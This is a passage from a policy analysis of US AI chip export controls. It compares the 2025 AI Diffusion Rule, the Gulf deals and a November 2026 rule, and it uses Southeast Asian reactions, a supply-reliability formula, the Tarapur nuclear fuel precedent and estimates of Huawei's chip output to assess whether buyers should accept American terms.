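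The limit disappeared for everyone else. A Malaysian company that gets a licence may train any model unless BIS adds a condition to the licence, and a Polish company does not need a licence.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Gulf deals, from May 2025 | Rule of 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Unlimited for Tier 1; capped for Tier 2, with up to 320,000 H100s per approved company by 2027 | Up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain in November 2025, with far larger plans | No general cap; licences for five added countries and for earlier controlled destinations |
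| **Price** | Security measures, fewer ties to China and a limit on training | Investment pledges, closer alignment on security and, for the UAE, matching data centres in America | Reports on shipments to US companies in the five countries; a licence for serving Chinese customers on a large scale |
| **Training limit** | Validated end users could not train controlled models outside Tier 1 without permission | None announced | None on models; a limit on computing power rented to Chinese companies |
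| **Checks** | Review before approval, yearly security certificates, chip inventories and audits | Security and reporting conditions, mostly unpublished | Exporters' checks on customers, licence reviews and shipment reports |
| **Legal form** | Regulation, never enforced | Political agreements, carried out through export licences | Regulation, in force and open for comment |

The Gulf column is the least certain because much of it comes from announcements. A licence can contain unpublished conditions, and one of these could in principle restrict training. But a secret condition would be little use as a model for other states, because they could not see what G42 had accepted or ask for the same terms.

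The arrangements also differ in who bears the burden. A Tier 2 company that wanted validated status in 2025 had to accept the training limit itself. In the Gulf, governments promised investment on behalf of their whole economies, and the companies received the chips. The 2026 rule puts much of its burden on data centre operators in third countries, who lose Chinese customers, although the aim is to restrain companies in China. This part of the rule is ordinary denial, because China has not agreed to the restraint and gets nothing in return.

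### Early reactions in Southeast Asia

Within a day, Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said Singapore wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. She met BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, on 17 November. The two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements.

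Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was not very worried about the trade figures. According to Tham, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Most of the rest never entered the country, because companies booked the sales in Singapore and shipped the chips elsewhere. Wong cared more about the chips that local companies and data centres use, and offered to help American officials check on them. Singapore had helped with such a check in June 2025, when BIS inspected Megaspeed, the cloud company at the centre of the smuggling investigation.

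Wong also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, although it acts against companies that use the country to get around them. Singapore's home affairs ministry had complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

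Malaysia had more to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless told operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington officially set out its requirements. The government also wanted to know how the rule treated data centres that provide services to third parties, which is how many of them earn their revenue.

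The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that Johari then asked the United States for the names of the chip importers because Malaysia did not have proper records of them. The request is reasonable because American exporters know their customers and report some sales to Washington, while the authorities who could inspect a warehouse in Johor may not know which ones hold the chips.

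On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as a response to the new rule. But the condition he described concerns chips made in Malaysia, while the rule's licence requirement concerns chips arriving at data centres there. He may have been talking about wider trade negotiations, and it is unclear from his answer whether Malaysia would object to its data centres turning Chinese customers away.

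Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, announced that the government had prepared three measures in response to US controls on AI chip exports, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). By 1 December the United States was offering to cooperate with Indonesia on secure AI exports.

On the same day, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, tried to reassure the region. He told reporters that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology and that Washington wanted Singapore to shape the standard for trusted data centres. *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) also quotes him on the rule's purpose: "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question." For Helberg, the other half was who could use the chip from abroad,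 and he did not ask what they might train on it.

Companies were harder to reassure. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that rumours spread in late November that Nvidia had stopped shipping servers to Singapore. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said the government had not confirmed them. Singapore's companies did not yet know whether they would qualify under the standard for trusted data centres that the country was being invited to write.

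## Whether a state could rely on the offer or do better elsewhere

A buyer considering the American offer had to weigh the number of chips, guess whether the supply would last, and compare the offer with what it could get without accepting the conditions.

### Weighing the offer

As an illustration, suppose that a state should accept if

pA − (1 − p)S − R > B

where:

- p is the chance that the supply lasts for as long as the state is counting on it
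- A is the value of access
- S is the loss if the supplier cuts it off, for example from half-empty data centres and customers who leave
- R is the value of what the state gives up
- B is the value of its best alternative

The units are arbitrary. If A is 100, S is 40, R is 20 and B is 50, the state should accept if 100p − 40(1 − p) − 20 > 50. This simplifies to 140p > 110, so p must be above about 0.79. If the promise involves no loss for the state, R is 0 and p only has to be above about 0.64.

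The same calculation gives the most that a supplier can ask for, which is less if the supplier is unreliable. A state that puts p at 0.9 should accept any promise from which it would lose less than 36, but one that puts p at 0.7 should refuse any promise from which it would lose more than 8.

The formula leaves out a good deal, including partial cuts in supply and government concessions that are hard to value. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the company made the promise about training while its government gave the security assurances, so each would have had to make its own calculation.

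### A promise that cost very little

For most Tier 2 states, R was close to zero for training, because few of their companies were planning a closed model above 10^26 operations in 2025. Training one would have taken 50,000 H100s about 58 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost about $140 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. The company would then have had to compete with the leading American developers and with free open models. Validated operators could still have run existing models and trained smaller ones.

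The United Arab Emirates was an exception, with a lot to give up under the training limit because it already had a national programme developing its own models. Operators with Chinese customers also had a lot to give up, but this was due to the conditions on ties with China.

A promise not to train a controlled model does not change what an operator does if it had no plans to train one. Suppose 50 operators accept the limit, and only one of them would otherwise have trained a controlled model. The United States then supplies chips to all 50 and prevents at most one training run. The operator that planned to train a controlled model also gives up the most by promising, so it is the most likely to turn down validated status and apply for an ordinary licence instead.

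There is still a case for securing promises early, when companies give up little by making them. Training at this scale becomes more affordable as chips improve, so a limit that had no effect on a Brazilian company in 2025 might have kept it from building a valuable product in 2028. The United States would have gained if the limit still bound the company by then, but BIS had not made clear whether it would.

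### How long would the supply last?

The rule set chip allowances for three years, but the US government, which had to honour them, abandoned the rule after four months. BIS had issued it as an interim final rule, which let the outgoing administration finish it before leaving office, but it had little support outside that administration.

Other export rules have been just as changeable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put another interim rule on hold until November 2026. That rule had extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates.

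Both changes loosened the controls, so most buyers gained from them. But a company that had replaced its Chinese network equipment in March 2025 to qualify for validated status would have spent the money for nothing. Poland offered no new controls on chips and ended up with better terms than any Tier 2 state could have earned under the rule. This gives buyers a reason to wait before accepting the next set of conditions.

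The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also tighten controls quickly. Under the November 2026 rule, after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, the commerce secretary can add countries to the five that need licences. BIS also says that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. A Polish company that needs no licence today may need one when it orders its next generation of chips.

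Supply can stop even if no official refuses a licence. A week after the November rule took effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro told buyers about the halt. It was unclear whether shipments would resume once the companies had worked out how to comply.

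### The fuel for Tarapur

India lost its supply of American nuclear fuel despite having a much firmer commitment from the United States than any Tier 2 state had for chips. Under a 1963 agreement, American firms helped build a nuclear power station at Tarapur, and the United States committed to supplying its fuel until 1993, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site.

India had also agreed not to buy the fuel elsewhere, Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the lower house of parliament in March 1978 (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States to Put off Release of Enriched Uranium*, 1978). A shipment of 7.6 tonnes of enriched uranium, due the previous September, still had not left the United States. President Jimmy Carter's administration had recommended an export licence, but the decision belonged to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency. Three environmental groups had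 asked the commission to reopen public hearings, and it had put off a decision because two members were absent. Desai said the delays had already forced Tarapur to generate less power.

The underlying dispute was over India's 1974 nuclear test. By the summer of 1976 the US government could no longer deny that American materials might have contributed to it, according to Sarkar (2019), in *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which barred nuclear trade with non-nuclear-weapon states that did not accept international safeguards on their whole nuclear programme. India had not accepted such a condition in 1963 and now refused it. In a statement quoted by Basu, Carter pledged to make "every effort consistent with American law" to keep Tarapur supplied, but American law had become the main obstacle to supplying it.

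India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, argued that a law passed in 1978 could not affect an agreement made in 1963. The Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982) records his exchange with members of the upper house. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief by an American group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, argues instead that India's breach of the agreement entitled the United States to suspend deliveries until India gave assurances that it would comply. On either view, India had some influence over p, since its own nuclear test led Congress to change the law.

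In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over as India's fuel supplier on the 1963 terms. France then asked for safeguards that would continue after 1993, which India had already refused to promise the United States. French fuel arrived in May 1983. Ten years later France announced that it too would stop supplying fuel, and some Indian officials suspected a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993).

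An American embargo on spare parts gives a rough idea of S. Business India (1993) reported that the embargo cut each reactor's rated output from 210 to 160 megawatts, or by about 24 per cent.

The pressure did not get India to accept the restraint that Washington wanted. Desai told parliament that signing the treaty would have brought plenty of fuel immediately, but he would not sign even if it meant closing the Tarapur nuclear plant, saying "if the cost is to close it, I will close it without hesitation". He valued staying outside the treaty more than anything the United States could offer. Sarkar concludes that Carter's diplomacy with India achieved little of substance.

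If chip supplies are cut off, the buyer's loss starts small and grows over time, because installed chips keep working, whereas a reactor stops when its fuel runs out. But the AI Diffusion Rule, like the Tarapur agreement, discouraged buyers from keeping a second supplier. It required validated end users to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips, which would have left them with less to fall back on if American supply failed.

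### Making supply more dependable

A treaty would be harder to abandon than a regulation, since two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it and dropping it would be more embarrassing. But Congress can override it in American law by passing a later statute. A treaty would also be slow to negotiate, and any chip it named might be obsolete before it took effect.

Congress could instead write the terms of supply into a statute. A new administration could not cancel them with a press release, but it might still grant licences slowly. Statutes also make mistakes harder to correct. Congress waited until December 2006 to let the president waive several of the legal requirements that stood in the way of nuclear cooperation with India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. That was 28 years after the law that had cut off Tarapur.

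A supplier could also agree to cover part of the buyer's losses from a cutoff, for example by placing money with a third party to be paid to the buyer if deliveries stop. The two sides could also agree that the buyer's promise ends when the supply does. Desai claimed this right for India, telling parliament that if the Americans said they could not supply the fuel, "we will not be bound by any restrictions". The UAE has no such right under its nuclear agreement, and the ban on enrichment can stay in force after cooperation ends.

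These terms would change the earlier example as follows:

| Change to the terms | p must be above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| The promise ends if supply ends | 0.75 |
| The supplier pays 40 if it cuts off supply | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The United States would have less leverage over a company that could train any model it liked once deliveries stopped, because it would hesitate to cut that company off for a minor breach.

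Stockpiling works better for uranium than for chips. Uranium stored in an international fuel bank, which President Carter proposed in 1977, would still be useful decades later, while a warehouse of AI chips would lose much of its value within a few years.

The last remedy is to have several suppliers. If each of two suppliers has a 70 per cent chance of lasting, and their fates are unrelated, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91 per cent. If one government can stop both, the chance may be no better than 70 per cent. Buyers of nuclear technology in the 1970s had some independent suppliers to choose from. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) describes how the United States struggled to restrain exports by France and West Germany, which had their own commercial interests. A buyer of AI chips in 2025 could choose between Nvidia and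 AMD, but US export law covered both. A buyer that wanted a supplier Washington could not easily stop had to look to China.

### Would refused buyers have turned to China?

Opponents of the rule, including Oracle, warned that it would hand foreign markets to Chinese companies. This was a claim about B.

For many buyers, however, the best alternative to accepting the conditions was still to use American chips. A Malaysian company that refused the training limit could apply for chips under the country cap, order 1,700 a year without a licence, or rent computing power in another country. But the US government could withdraw these options too, so they offered little protection against a change in US policy.

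Huawei, whose Ascend line competes with Nvidia's products, was the most likely supplier of Chinese chips. Estimates of its 2025 output varied widely. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House subcommittee that China could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported in September 2025 that people familiar with Huawei's plans expected up to a million dies, the individual pieces of silicon used in chips. Huawei's 910C chip contains two dies, so a million would make 500,000 chips.

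Epoch AI later put the 2025 figure at 800,000 chips, four times Kessler's maximum. It estimates 1.5 million for 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because each Huawei chip is also much weaker, the difference in computing power is far larger:

| | Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Measured by theoretical computing speed, Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent if Epoch AI's estimates are off by as much as it thinks plausible. The gap is probably wider in practice because Nvidia's software is more mature.

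The argument against the warnings about China depends on this shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tested this argument by assuming that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and two million in 2026. Even then, Huawei would have had about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026. The 2025 assumption was meant to be extreme but matches what Epoch AI now believes happened, yet the conclusion has held up because Nvidia's output grew so fast.

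High-bandwidth memory became the main limit on Huawei's AI chip output, and building more processor factories would not remove it. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, the Chinese chip manufacturer, would soon have enough capacity to stop holding Huawei back. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

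Chinese companies also had the easiest access to Huawei's chips, yet many worked hard to get American ones. Smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimate, which is three-quarters of the computing power it expects Huawei to produce in 2026. ByteDance planned to lease hundreds of megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia. Access through Malaysia was still in dispute in November 2026, when the Malaysian company YTL Power International denied a report that its data centres had helped give Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips, according to Tanner, in *YTL denies report that its data centre gave China access*. Chinese companies would have had much less reason to rent abroad if Huawei's chips had been a good substitute.

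### What a single state could buy

Even if Huawei produces less than Nvidia overall, it could supply one country with as much computing power as the 2025 country cap allowed. The cap was worth about 50,000 H100s, or less than 6 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Huawei could supply that much by making some Chinese customers wait, if the Chinese government wanted to win over a particular country. It could not do this for dozens of countries at once, or fill the data centres that three approved companies could have built in Malaysia by 2027, which would have held the equivalent of 960,000 H100s.

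Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar. But the two chips move data to and from memory at about the same speed per dollar, and that speed often limits how quickly a model can answer users' questions. A state that mainly wanted to run existing models would therefore have given up less by choosing Huawei than one that wanted to train a large model.

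Huawei's efforts to export AI chips were still tentative in mid-2026. In June, the head of its cloud business in Latin America said the company was considering Ascend chips for the region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). The Straits Times reported that by September Huawei was exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets and preparing to unveil the Ascend 960, a new chip planned for sale in 2027 (*Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026).

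Malaysia was the most promising customer for Chinese AI chips. Its government was leaning towards Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project meant to give the country more control over its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). But it had not announced a supplier, and the number of chips was unclear, as Wang (2026) pointed out in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* therefore spoke too soon when it described this as the first known case of a foreign government opting for Chinese AI chips over American ones. Even if the whole budget went on chips at $20,000 each, it would buy fewer than 25,000.

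In September 2026, Malaysian buyers without Chinese parent companies could still order Nvidia chips without a licence. The government's interest in Huawei therefore does not fit the simplest version of the warning, that states turn to Huawei when Washington refuses them chips. Malaysia may instead have wanted to depend on more than one supplier, and American policy over the previous two years had given it good reason to.

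A state that bought from Huawei might have put its American supply at risk, which made the Chinese offer less attractive as a supplement. On the day it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also warned that using certain Chinese chips could break American law, and it named the Huawei 910C, which Malaysia was considering. *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework*, an alert from the law firm Kirkland, explains that US rules forbid anyone to buy or use a controlled item if they know that someone violated export controls in producing or supplying it. BIS presumed that such a violation had occurred with these chips.

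A Chinese offer can still be useful to a state that never accepts it. Huawei's bid to build a data centre for the Egyptian government led the Trump administration to work on a rival bid, according to Syzov's *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report on Malaysia.

Chinese AI models were a more serious alternative than Chinese chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model a week after BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, and by late 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese. Any state could download these models without US permission, but it still needed chips to run them, and they worked on American chips. The Chinese models made it easier to do without American models, but they may have increased demand for American chips.

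In early 2025, a buyer that wanted a large cluster had no good Chinese alternative, which could make even an unreliable American offer worth taking. If B in the earlier example falls from 50 to 20, the state should accept whenever p is above 0.57, or above 0.43 if it gives up nothing by making the promise. By September 2026, the American advantage was already weakening for small government projects. It may last much longer for large clusters, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.
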